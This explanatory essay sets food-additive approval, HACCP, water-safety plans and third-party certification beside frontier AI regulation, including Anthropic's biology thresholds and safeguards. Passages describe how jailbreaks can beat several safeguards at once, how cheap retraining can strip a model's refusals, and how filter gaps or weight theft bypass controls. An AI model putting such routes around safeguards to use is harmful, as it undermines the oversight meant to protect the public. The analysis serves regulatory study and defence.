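The acceptable daily intake is the amount of a substance that the FDA considers safe to consume every day over a lifetime. To calculate it, toxicologists find the highest dose that did not harm laboratory animals and divide it by a safety factor. The eCFR's *Food Additive Safety* sets this factor at 100 unless the evidence justifies another. By convention, one factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and another for some people being more sensitive than others.

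The Food Safety Commission of Japan, or FSCJ (2013), went through this calculation for advantame. Daily doses of 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight affected the animals' general condition. The commission therefore took 500 milligrams, from a study of rabbits, as the highest harmless dose:

500 mg/kg ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 5 mg/kg a day

5 mg/kg × 50 kg = 250 mg a day for a person weighing 50 kg

It estimated that the average person would consume 3.57 milligrams a day, about a seventieth of the limit.

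The FDA has a limit of 32.8 mg/kg for the same sweetener, more than six times higher. If it also divided by 100, it must have accepted a dose of 3,280 mg/kg as harmless. Before dividing, officials have to choose a study and decide which effects count as harm. In this case the gap between the two limits matters little, because expected consumption is far below both.

The method assumes that there is a dose below which the substance does no harm, that a factor of ten covers the difference between rabbits and people, and that the experiments could have detected the harm. If a dose injures 1 animal in 100, a group of 20 animals will show no injuries about 82 percent of the time. The estimate of intake also assumes that people will eat roughly as predicted.

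Congress did not accept the first assumption for cancer. Under the statute, which OpenJurist reproduces, no additive counts as safe if it "is found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". This provision, known as the Delaney Clause, sets no minimum dose, so it treats a trace of a weak carcinogen the same as a large amount of a strong one.

### Substances that companies declare safe

The exemption covers substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS) for their intended use. Henderson (2026) explains in *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notifications for Ingredients Introduced to U.S. Food Supply* that the exemption was originally meant to keep widely used, familiar ingredients on the market without extensive review. A substance in common use before 1958 can qualify on that history. A newer one needs scientific evidence of the same quantity and quality as a petition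 would require, and most of that evidence should be published.

Under the rules, a company using the exemption must still do the research but doesn't have to wait for approval. In practice, it can choose its own experts, conclude in private that the substance is safe and start selling it without telling the FDA. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement that scientists generally recognise the substance as safe, since they can't do so if they don't know about it.

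Since 1998 companies have been able to notify the FDA voluntarily. The FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, an analysis of the likely costs and benefits of reform, reports 1,234 notices for human food by March 2025. The agency had no questions about 924 of them and found the evidence insufficient in 17. Another 90 were still pending, and in the other 203 cases the company asked the FDA to stop evaluating the notice. Because notification was voluntary, a company could still sell the substance after making such a request, though the request does not prove that the substance is dangerous.

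Nobody knows how many substances entered the food supply without a notice. A 2011 study estimated 1,000 in human food, and the FDA now assumes between 1,000 and 3,000 in human and animal food together. An industry association's expert panel evaluated a further 1,740 flavourings, which are less hidden because the association publishes its conclusions. For its cost estimates, the FDA assumes that the unreported substances resemble the reported ones. That may be too optimistic, since a company with weak evidence has more reason to avoid the agency.

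Caffeinated alcoholic drinks show how the exemption can fail. Caffeine was on the FDA's list of safe ingredients for cola, at up to 0.02 percent, but this was not evidence that it was safe in alcohol. Several companies added it to strong malt drinks and sold them for years before the FDA asked for evidence of safety in 2009. The next year the FDA warned four companies that the caffeine in their products was an unsafe additive, partly because it could keep drinkers from noticing how drunk they were.

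The FDA controls a similar exemption for packaging much more tightly. A chemical that migrates from packaging into food can be exempt from the petition requirement if its concentration in the diet is at most 0.5 parts per billion, or 1.5 micrograms a day for someone who consumes three kilograms of food and drink. Suspected carcinogens do not qualify. The company must send its data to the FDA, which may assume that all of the chemical migrates if the company has not measured how much does. The FDA decides by letter, can refuse even when the concentration is low enough, and keeps a list of the exemptions it has granted.

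### The attempt to close the route

In March 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told the FDA to explore eliminating the self-declared route, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications* (2026). The rule the agency proposed in August 2026 would keep the route but make notification compulsory. Henderson points out that a company could still start selling a substance before notifying the FDA or while the agency evaluates the notice. The FDA would have up to 45 days to decide whether to accept a notice for filing and 180 days to respond, with two possible extensions of 90 days each. A substance could therefore be on sale for more than a year before the FDA gave an opinion.

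The proposal would close one gap, because a company that asked the FDA to stop evaluating its notice would no longer meet the requirement to notify. But a company whose evidence the FDA found insufficient would still meet it, and the agency would have to act separately to remove the substance from the market. The penalty for not notifying also looks weak. According to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026), the FDA would treat a failure to notify as a factor in choosing which substances to review after they go on sale.

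For a limited time, makers of substances already on the market could file a shorter form that reports the identity, uses and amounts without the full safety case. Ronholm and Hansen (2026), in *A Regulatory Mirage*, object that the duty to submit safety data covers only new substances and new uses, and doubt that the FDA has enough staff for the extra work. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, or CSPI (2026), called the proposal an important step but urged New York's governor to sign a bill that would also require companies to disclose the evidence for existing ingredients.

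The FDA can't simply require approval for these substances, because the 1958 law exempts them. Kelley Drye's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026) predicts a dispute over whether the agency even has the authority to require notices. The FDA extended the original comment deadline of 9 December 2026 after food manufacturers asked for more time (Beach, 2026, *FDA extends comment period for GRAS proposed rule*). Companies would have about 20 months to comply after the final rule is published, so the requirement is unlikely to apply before autumn 2028.

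The European Union has no such self-declared route. Its 2015 novel food regulation requires authorisation before sale for any food that Europeans did not eat to a significant degree before 15 May 1997. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the risk when the Commission asks for its opinion, and the Commission adds approved foods to a public list with their conditions of use. Traditional foods from outside the EU have a faster route if people there have eaten them safely for at least 25 years, but national authorities and the Authority can still object before sale.

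European companies judge for themselves only whether a food is novel, and they must consult a national authority if they are unsure. This leaves less room for self-interest than the American exemption, because novelty depends on sales and consumption before 1997, which are easier to check than a private opinion about safety.

### What brings an AI model under review

American food law covers every added substance unless an exemption applies, so an unfamiliar food chemical needs approval by default. Rules for frontier AI mostly apply only to models that meet a stated threshold. A model that turns out to be dangerous in an unexpected way may therefore fall under no special duties.

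The usual line is the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶, ten times as many. A common approximation for the number of operations is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model learns from. For a hypothetical model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens:

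6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This model would be above the European line but below California's.

Such a threshold is useful because a developer can calculate the number before training starts, and an inspector can check it against computing records. It also spares small developers, who can't afford runs of that size. But computation is only a rough guide to ability, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that first required 10²⁶ operations would require about 3 × 10²⁵ a year later and about 4 × 10²⁴ after three years, below both thresholds. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same ability, which would bring in more and more developers.

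Changes after training cause another problem. A developer can connect a finished model to new tools or train a small model on its answers. California counts both the original training computation and the computation a developer uses to modify a model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original computation, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations for the model above. Retraining a published model to stop refusing dangerous requests would take only a tiny fraction of that.

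The two laws also differ in who decides that a model falls outside them. In California, the developer applies the definition itself, though the state can challenge its decision in court. In the EU, a provider whose model is above the threshold must notify the Commission and can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The EU's approach is closer to the FDA's packaging exemption than to the self-declared one.

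### Capability, spending and number of users

A threshold based on capability would be closer to what regulators care about, but someone has to test the model to find out whether the rule applies. If only the developer tests it, the developer can exempt itself, much as a food company can. The American framework avoids part of this problem because the director of the NSA decides which models are covered. But participation is voluntary, so a developer can avoid the decision by not asking for it.

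Spending is easier to audit. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A spending threshold exempts universities and small companies, but falling costs make it less effective, just as they do a compute threshold. California's current law bases the heaviest duties on the developer's revenue, which is harder to avoid by making one model cheaper. A small company with a dangerous model would still be exempt from those duties.

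The number of users is a good measure of exposure for harms that spread widely, such as bad medical advice. The Commission may consider it when designating models, and 10,000 registered business users in the EU is enough to presume a large effect on the market. But a developer doesn't know this number until after release. And a model with 50 users could do great harm if one of them used it to build a weapon.

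A combination would probably work better than any of these alone. Developers could notify the regulator of every training run above a fairly low threshold of computation or spending, and officials could run a short capability test to decide which models need a full review. A developer seeking an exemption would have to submit evidence, and missing evidence would count against it, as it does for packaging. Officials would publish the exemptions and limit each one to stated uses, so a company could not use a model's record as a writing assistant to justify selling it as a hacking tool. This would still miss a dangerous model trained below the notification threshold, and the regulator would need enough staff to do the short tests quickly.

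### Whether AI has a safe dose

Some harms from AI depend on the amount of use. An hour a week with a chatbot may not harm a lonely person, even if ten hours a day would, and a fraudster who can send 20 messages does less damage than one who can send 20 million. Limits on use make sense for these risks, and researchers could in principle look for a level below which harm is negligible.

The gravest risks from AI have no safe level, because one correct answer might give an attacker the missing step in making a weapon. If a service handles 100 million conversations a day and 1 in 10 million gives an attacker real help, that happens ten times a day. Safeguards that cut the rate by a factor of 100 would reduce this to once every ten days, which is a large improvement but still not safe. Dividing a food additive's dose by 100, by contrast, is meant to keep people below the level where harm begins.

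Intake is also harder to control for an AI model than for a food ingredient. Surveys of ordinary diets are a fair guide to people's exposure to a sweetener, because people who eat sweetened yogurt aren't seeking a harmful dose. An attacker using a model wants the harmful answer and can open several accounts to get around a limit on one.

The Delaney Clause fits this kind of risk better because it allows no dose. But a literal ban on giving attackers any help would rule out almost every capable AI model, as well as search engines and textbooks. A regulator would have to specify how much help is too much, compared with what attackers can already get elsewhere.

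The safety factor may be more useful than the safe dose. Tests of AI models can miss abilities, as small animal studies can miss rare injuries, so it is sensible to require stronger safeguards before a model reaches the dangerous level. A regulator could set this margin by choosing an easier task that models are expected to master first, and requiring the safeguards once a model can do it. This works only if abilities arrive in the expected order. Dividing a test score by 100 would not work, because a model that scores 60 percent on a biology test is not twice as dangerous as one that scores 30 percent.

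## Food plants and waterworks: the risk management system

An approved ingredient can still make people ill if a factory handles it badly. Regulators of food factories and waterworks therefore examine how a company controls hazards from day to day, as well as what it sells. A company's standing procedure for finding hazards, setting limits, monitoring them and correcting failures is called a risk management system. The main laws on frontier AI require developers to have something similar.

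Tests on the finished product would miss too much contamination. If 1 carton of milk in 1,000 contains dangerous bacteria, a laboratory that opens 100 cartons has about a 10 percent chance of finding any, and the dairy can't sell the opened cartons. The American food company Pillsbury faced this problem in the 1960s while making meals for astronauts. Working with NASA and the US Army, it began to control the production process instead, and its method became hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP).

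### The seven steps of HACCP in a dairy

The international guidance on HACCP is *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (2022), part of a food code called the Codex Alimentarius. It leaves most dangers to ordinary hygiene, such as clean surfaces and careful workers. HACCP is for significant hazards, the ones reasonably likely to reach an unacceptable level if nobody controls them. In a dairy that pasteurises milk, the steps look roughly like this:

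1. Analyse the hazards. Raw milk can contain *Salmonella*, *Listeria* and dangerous strains of *E. coli*, and clean milking can't keep them out completely.
2. Find the critical control points, where a control is essential. In this dairy the main one is the pasteuriser.
3. Set a critical limit, which is something staff can observe or measure that separates acceptable food from unacceptable food. A common limit for milk is 72 °C for at least 15 seconds.
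4. Monitor the limit. A thermometer records the temperature of the milk as it leaves the holding tube, and the speed of the pump determines how long the milk was in there.
5. Correct any deviation. If the temperature drops too low, a valve sends the milk back through the heater. Staff then have to find the cause and decide what to do with any milk that got past.
6. Verify that the controls work. Staff compare the thermometer with a more accurate one, and test the milk for an enzyme that proper pasteurisation destroys.
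7. Keep records, so that an inspector can see what happened on the days she wasn't there.

The critical limit makes the method practical because a dairy can read a thermometer immediately, while a laboratory may need days to grow bacteria from a milk sample. The temperature is informative only because earlier experiments established how much heat kills the bacteria. Codex uses the term "validation" for such evidence that a control can work, and Food Safety Magazine notes that the 2020 revision of the code called for validated limits at every critical control point. The dairy also needs verification, which checks that the control is working, because a well-chosen temperature limit doesn't help if the thermometer is broken.

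US law requires many food factories to have a written plan of this kind, but the FDA doesn't have to approve it before production begins. Inspectors read the plan, compare it with the factory's records and watch the work. This lets a small agency oversee far more food than it could test. The weakness is that inspectors who rarely visit depend heavily on the company's paperwork.

### Water safety plans

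The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends a similar approach for drinking water, and its *Water safety plan manual* (2023) explains it step by step. According to *Water Safety Planning*, a guide from the International Water Association (IWA), a supplier studies its complete system, works out where problems could arise, puts barriers in place beforehand, and makes sure every part keeps working. The system includes the land around the source and the pipes after the treatment works, so a supplier might ask a farmer to move cattle away from a well before paying for a better filter.

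There is some evidence that these plans reduce illness. Iceland was one of the first countries to make them compulsory, and a team led by Maria Gunnarsdottir later examined water tests and health records there. After waterworks adopted a plan, fewer water samples failed to meet the regulations, and people were about 14 percent less likely to develop a clinical case of diarrhoea. The study was observational, so part of the improvement could have come from other changes, such as new pipes or better-trained staff.

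A safety procedure doesn't work if people only pretend to follow it. In May 2000, heavy rain washed bacteria from cattle manure into a shallow well in Walkerton, Ontario. Seven people died and more than 2,000 fell ill. The town's operators were supposed to measure the chlorine in the water every day, but a public inquiry found that they had often skipped the measurement, used too little chlorine and written false figures in the daily records. Government inspectors had visited the works but had not stopped this. The inquiry concluded that continuous monitors for chlorine and cloudiness at the well would have prevented the outbreak. Such monitors can raise an alarm or shut off a pump without relying on operators' records.

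### How a treatment plant earns credit for its barriers

Sewage is about the hardest source of drinking water to make safe. California's rules for direct potable reuse, in force since October 2024, let a supplier treat municipal wastewater and send it straight into the drinking water system. The legislature asked for a study of the idea in 2010. According to the State Water Resources Control Board's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2023), the law also required an expert panel to find that the criteria would adequately protect public health. Before getting a permit, a supplier must prepare a water safety plan, an engineering report and an operations plan, among other documents.

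Engineers measure a treatment barrier in logs, each of which is a tenfold reduction. One log removes 90 percent of the organisms, two remove 99 percent, and so on. If several barriers fail independently of each other, their logs add up to a total, L. For small risks, a person's chance of infection is then approximately:

yearly risk ≈ 365 × infectivity × concentration × litres drunk per day × 10^(−L)

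Infectivity is the chance that one swallowed organism causes an infection. The concentration is the number of organisms per litre before treatment.

California's older rules cover indirect reuse, in which the treated water first passes through the ground or a reservoir. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives their target as less than 1 infection per 10,000 people a year. One calculation behind those rules assumed up to 10,000 *Cryptosporidium* parasites per litre of sewage, and its allowable concentration in drinking water implies an infectivity of about 0.08 for someone who drinks two litres a day. With the required ten logs:

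365 × 0.08 × 10,000 × 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00006, or about 1 in 17,000 a year

This meets the target, but nine logs would give about 1 in 1,700 and miss it.

For direct reuse, the state started from the highest density of organisms it expected in raw sewage, as EPA explains. It then required spare capacity of four logs for each type of organism:

| Organism | Minimum at all times | Required design, and at least 90 percent of operating time each month |
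|---|---|---|
| Intestinal viruses | 16 logs | 20 logs |
| *Giardia* | 10 logs | 14 logs |
| *Cryptosporidium* | 11 logs | 15 logs |

A short failure can create more risk than a year of normal operation. In the example above, if a fault reduced the treatment to six logs for one day, each consumer would face a 1 in 625 chance of infection that day, which is 16 times the allowance for the whole year.

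The California Code of Regulations' *Pathogen Control* therefore regulates how the plant reaches its total. For each type of organism, the plant needs at least four separate processes, each worth at least one log. The plant can count no more than six logs from any one process, however well it performs in tests. The processes must also include a membrane, a chemical and ultraviolet light, unless an independent panel has reviewed an alternative. *Cryptosporidium* survives ordinary chlorination well, so four chlorine tanks in a row would share a weakness.

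The operator must validate each credit. Testers challenge the process with the organism most resistant to that kind of treatment, or with a stand-in for it. The credit can't exceed the reduction achieved in 95 percent of the results. The study must also identify a property that tracks the reduction and that instruments can measure continuously, as temperature does for milk. In operation, a control system adds up the log reductions in real time and automatically stops delivery if the total falls below the minimum. The operator then has 60 minutes to tell the state and every water system that receives the water.

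### The same steps in AI law

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to HACCP. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to run a risk management system for as long as the product is in use. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, and update the risk assessment with what it learns after release. Any remaining risk must be acceptable, but the provider usually judges this itself.

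Article 9 does not apply to general-purpose models as such. Their providers can instead follow the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the act's duties on systemic risk. Under the code, a company writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk, largely by what a model can do, and states which safeguards each level requires. The company must consider at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control over AI.

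California's SB 53 requires a similar framework. Large developers must describe how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, choose safeguards and check that these are adequate, use outside assessors, protect model weights and respond to incidents. They must also cover risks from using a model inside the company. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law lets companies design their own practices because they have most of the expertise, and has government bodies check their claims. Food inspectors have a similar role, but they have the advantage of known safety limits, such as the temperature that kills *Salmonella*.

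Most of these frameworks depend on capability thresholds. These are somewhat like critical limits, because crossing one should trigger a fixed response, in this case stronger safeguards. But a dairy's critical limit, which requires milk to reach 72 °C, applies to the control, while a capability threshold applies to the hazard. Crossing the threshold is more like discovering that raw milk contains bacteria. A developer would still need a limit for the safeguard itself, such as the largest share of dangerous requests that a filter may let through.

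### Anthropic's biology thresholds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines the two thresholds Anthropic uses for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new kind of weapon.

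On two long virology tasks used to test for CB-1, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts. Anthropic says it is hard to be sure that a model has crossed the threshold, but it treats its recent models as if they had. It therefore applies filters and access controls, rewards people who report jailbreaks, and protects the weights against theft. Dairies take a similar precaution when they heat all their milk without first counting the bacteria.

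CB-2 depends much more on judgement. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The wording of the threshold had also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier version covered models that could assist moderately resourced teams backed by experts, while the new one required a model to stand in for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but helping a team is normally easier than replacing its most valuable member, so Mythos 5 would have been harder to clear under the old wording. A dairy that changed its critical limit would need evidence that the new limit still protected people.

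In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2. Experts in biology and chemistry had tried to plan attacks with the model and rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4, the rating for a world-leading expert. Anthropic noted that the model produced few original ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch.

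A defensive exercise in the same system card is less reassuring. Five teams used the model to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had only general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests the model can make up for much of the gap between a general biologist and an ordinary specialist. It doesn't show whether the model could replace one of the few leading experts in a field, as CB-2 requires.

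Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion. The model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2. Anthropic nevertheless gave it the expanded biology safeguards it had applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, in effect adding a safety margin below the threshold. These safeguards also restrict some legitimate research.

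In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2, although the numbers were higher than before. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of two planning exercises with 16 participants each. Thirteen participants in one exercise and 14 in the other thought the task would have been impossible without the model in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

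Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these documents in detail, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what number would have changed it. Each model is a little better than the last, so no single release looks like the moment to act. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold the models back, and he is not convinced these tests would reveal the resulting jump in ability in advance. Testers can only try the methods they know, and a user might discover a better one months after release. Dairies don't face this problem, because the bacteria that pasteurization kills at 72 °C don't suddenly become able to survive it.

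### Which steps AI frameworks lack

The main HACCP steps all have some equivalent in AI. The example in the table is again the misuse of a model to make biological weapons.

| HACCP step | Nearest equivalent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Descriptions of how attackers might use a model | Can miss unfamiliar dangers |
| Critical control point | Filters, access checks, security for the weights | Some uses may bypass a control |
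| Critical limit | Capability threshold | Often has no number, and the company can reword it |
| Monitoring | Tests before release, screening of conversations afterwards | Tests may understate a model's ability |
| Correction | Stronger safeguards, blocked accounts, fixes for jailbreaks | Nobody can recall an answer |
| Verification | Outside testing and review | Not consistent across risks |
| Records | System cards and risk reports | Companies withhold some evidence |

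Outside assessments have found the same gaps across the industry. In late 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, named an AI ability that would make them pause development, or had a systematic way to look for unknown risks. The researchers chose the criteria themselves, and a company's practice can be better than its written framework. But a company that adopted the best practice already in use for each criterion would still have scored only 52 percent, so all twelve fell short on some of the same criteria.

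Verification of the CB-2 decisions is also limited. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent critique, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably did not cross the threshold, but points out that the decision relied on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemistry. One of the three rated the model's help at zero, while the other two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert. Changing one member of such a small panel can easily change the result.

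The critique also questions one of the automated tests. Human participants had two to three hours for a task on designing RNA sequences, which would cost perhaps $300 to $750 at the going rate. The model was limited to about $50 worth of text. If more computation would have raised its score, the test understated what a determined user could get from the model. Anthropic gave outside evaluators access to the model to study other risks, such as its ability to work autonomously, but had disclosed no independent assessment of its CB-2 decision. The reviewers wanted an assessor to see the unpublished evidence and report a conclusion publicly, a role close to that of a food inspector checking a company's records.

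Monitoring and correction have a mixed record. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* describes a case from September 2026 in which Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development, so at least some of the monitoring leads to action. But a month earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself and downgraded the conclusion of its February report. Although the case does not show that any contractor misused a model, it shows that a company can describe a control in a framework and run it for the public, yet leave many conversations uncovered for most of a year.

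Filters can also be too strict, which gives companies a good reason to relax them. In August, Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards to reduce false alarms, so that the model blocked about 85 percent fewer biology requests, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The model still blocked work in areas such as virology and toxicology that could serve either research or weapons. If nearly all of the newly permitted requests are harmless, the change helps many biologists and reduces safety only slightly. To judge that, a regulator would need to know how many dangerous requests got through before and after the change. A water plant that changed a treatment process in a way its tests hadn't covered would have to validate the process again.

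### Why barriers against attackers don't simply add up

Adding up log credits for AI safeguards would overstate protection if the same requests can beat more than one safeguard. Suppose a model's training to refuse and a separate filter each stop 99 percent of dangerous requests. Each would earn two logs, for a total of four, which implies that 1 request in 10,000 gets through. But if half of the requests that beat one barrier use a trick that also beats the other, at least 1 in 200 gets through. The total is then at most about 2.3 logs, and a third barrier with the same weakness would hardly increase it.

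A block rate measured in tests can also become outdated in a day. Once someone publishes a new jailbreak, other attackers can copy it, and far more than 1 in 200 attempts may then succeed, even though the safeguards haven't changed since their validation.

AI regulators could still require variety, as California does. A rule might require several kinds of safeguard that depend on different information, and cap how much a developer can rely on any one. For example, a filter examines what a user asks, an identity check establishes who is asking, and a review of the account's history can reveal a pattern across many innocent-looking questions. Rewording a request to get past the filter does not help a user forge a research laboratory's credentials. Regulators could use such a rule to find weak points, but they should not add up the safeguards' block rates and treat the total as a measured level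 of protection.

It would also have to look for ways around the barriers. If 1 litre in 1,000 bypasses all treatment at a water plant, the plant can't achieve more than a three-log reduction, however good its filters are. The contractors' conversations bypassed Anthropic's biology filters in this way. Theft of the weights would bypass every safeguard on the developer's servers.

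## Water pipes and chemicals: certification by independent laboratories

Pipes, valves, tank linings and treatment chemicals all release traces of what they contain, so a waterworks can deliver contaminants even if it treats its water perfectly. In the United States, private laboratories certify these products against published standards, and the manufacturers pay for the work. No federal agency approves the products. Several AI proposals would similarly have developers hire outside auditors.

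### How a federal job became a private one

Until 1974 the FDA treated drinking water as a food and approved what went into it. The Safe Drinking Water Act then made the EPA responsible for public supplies. The EPA could limit contaminants in drinking water but had no duty to approve the products that touched it, so it offered manufacturers advisory opinions. According to *Use of Additives in Drinking Water Is Subject to Third-Party Certification*, by the early 1980s the agency could no longer keep up with the requests. In 1988 it closed the programme and endorsed certification by a consortium led by NSF, a private non-profit organisation.

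NSF worked with regulators, water suppliers and manufacturers to write Standard 60 for treatment chemicals and Standard 61 for everything from water mains to taps. Apart from limits on lead, federal law doesn't require products to comply with Standard 61, but the states have made compliance hard to avoid. NSF surveyed state drinking water agencies and found that 49 states have laws, regulations or policies on the standard, though Wyoming only recommends it. 43 states require components to have a certificate from an accredited certifier.

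### From formula to listing

The manufacturer first gives the certifier the product's full formula, including likely impurities. The certifier keeps this confidential, and its chemists and toxicologists use it to decide which substances to test for. Inspectors also visit the factory to check that it uses the disclosed ingredients.

The laboratory soaks samples of the product in specially prepared water and measures what leaches out. It then has to convert the result, because a sample in a small tank touches much more surface per litre than water in a large main does:

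concentration at the tap = laboratory concentration × (surface per litre in use ÷ surface per litre in the laboratory)

Suppose the laboratory uses 500 square centimetres of pipe wall per litre and finds 20 micrograms of a contaminant per litre. A main 40 centimetres wide has only 100 square centimetres of wall per litre:

20 × 100/500 = 4 micrograms per litre

Certifiers allow a single product to contribute only a share of the drinking water limit, because the water also passes through pumps, valves and fittings that may release the same contaminant. If the limit is 10 micrograms, ten products that each released 4 micrograms would bring the total to 40. When nobody knows how many products release the contaminant, the usual share is a tenth. In this example that share is 1 microgram, so this pipe fails even though it releases less than the full limit.

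For treatment chemicals, the calculation starts from the largest dose a waterworks may use. A chemical containing 10 milligrams of the same contaminant per kilogram, dosed at 50 milligrams per litre, adds 0.5 micrograms of the contaminant to each litre of water and passes.

A product that passes goes on the certifier's public list and may carry its mark. Inspectors then make unannounced visits to every factory that produces it, compare the product with the original formula and take samples for retesting. The listing covers only the product named in it. UL, another certifier, warns that a device "made with certified components" is not itself certified.

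The requirements also become stricter over time. From 2028, detections of several PFAS (long-lasting industrial chemicals) will count towards whether a product complies, according to IAPMO R&T's *Water Systems Certification*.

### The European lists of permitted substances

From 31 December 2026, the European Union will replace its members' separate rules with one system. According to a European Commission guide, manufacturers may use only substances on common "positive lists" and must then get a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has designated to assess products. The certificate lasts five years and is valid throughout the EU. The first lists, published in April 2024, drew on members' existing national lists, according to UL.

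If a country has set criteria for national certificates, a product with a valid certificate on the starting date can stay on sale there until the end of 2032. A product launched in 2027 without a national certificate must comply immediately. If it contains an unlisted substance, the manufacturer must first ask the European Chemicals Agency to assess the substance and wait for the Commission to add it to the list. Treatment chemicals remain under national rules.

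American certifiers mainly check how much of a substance gets into the water, while the European system also restricts products to listed substances. The lists give some protection against a chemical that the laboratory didn't think to measure, but they also slow down new materials. They don't guarantee a quick response to new evidence, because products containing a delisted substance can generally keep their certificates until the five-year term ends.

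### The PIP breast implants

The main weakness of private certification is that the manufacturer chooses and pays the certifier. *EnviroMail 08 USA* (2019), a newsletter from the testing company ALS, points out that regulators should accept every accredited certifier's work equally, so people can choose one on service and price. This keeps costs down, but a strict certifier may lose business to a lenient one whose certificate is equally valid.

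The best-known failure of a private certifier comes from European medical device regulation, which also relies on notified bodies. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, had approval to make breast implants with medical-grade silicone, but for years it filled most of them with a cheaper industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that certified PIP's quality system, visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial gel and showed the auditors false records.

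French surgeons noticed that the implants were rupturing unusually often, and government inspectors discovered the gel in March 2010. By then several hundred thousand women around the world had received PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

TÜV had checked PIP's procedures and design documents but had not analysed the gel in finished implants. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to test devices or make surprise visits, although they had to act if they saw evidence of a problem. A Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021.

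PIP deceived its certifier, so the case is stronger evidence against shallow checks than against the way certifiers are paid. But a certifier that depends on its clients' fees has little reason to check more thoroughly than the rules require. Credit rating agencies are a clearer example of the payment problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave high ratings to risky securities issued by the banks that paid their fees.

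### Keeping certifiers honest

Accreditation, in which another body checks a certifier's laboratories, staff and independence, helps to exclude incompetent firms. It wouldn't have been enough in the PIP case, because TÜV was a large, officially designated body. Surprise inspections would have been more useful. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires at least one every five years, with tests of the products, and American water certifiers already inspect without notice.

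The same regulation generally prevents a lead auditor from auditing one manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Rotation brings in someone who hasn't grown used to the client's explanations, although the certifying firm can keep the contract. Making certifiers liable for negligence gives the firm itself a reason to be careful. Liability is a weaker deterrent if courts take a decade to decide, or if the damage far exceeds what the certifier could pay.

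A more direct remedy is to stop manufacturers from choosing their auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where private auditors measured pollution for the regulator. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants went on to pollute less. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed.

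### What state laws require of AI auditors

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large frontier AI developers. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A company that skips its audit could face a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

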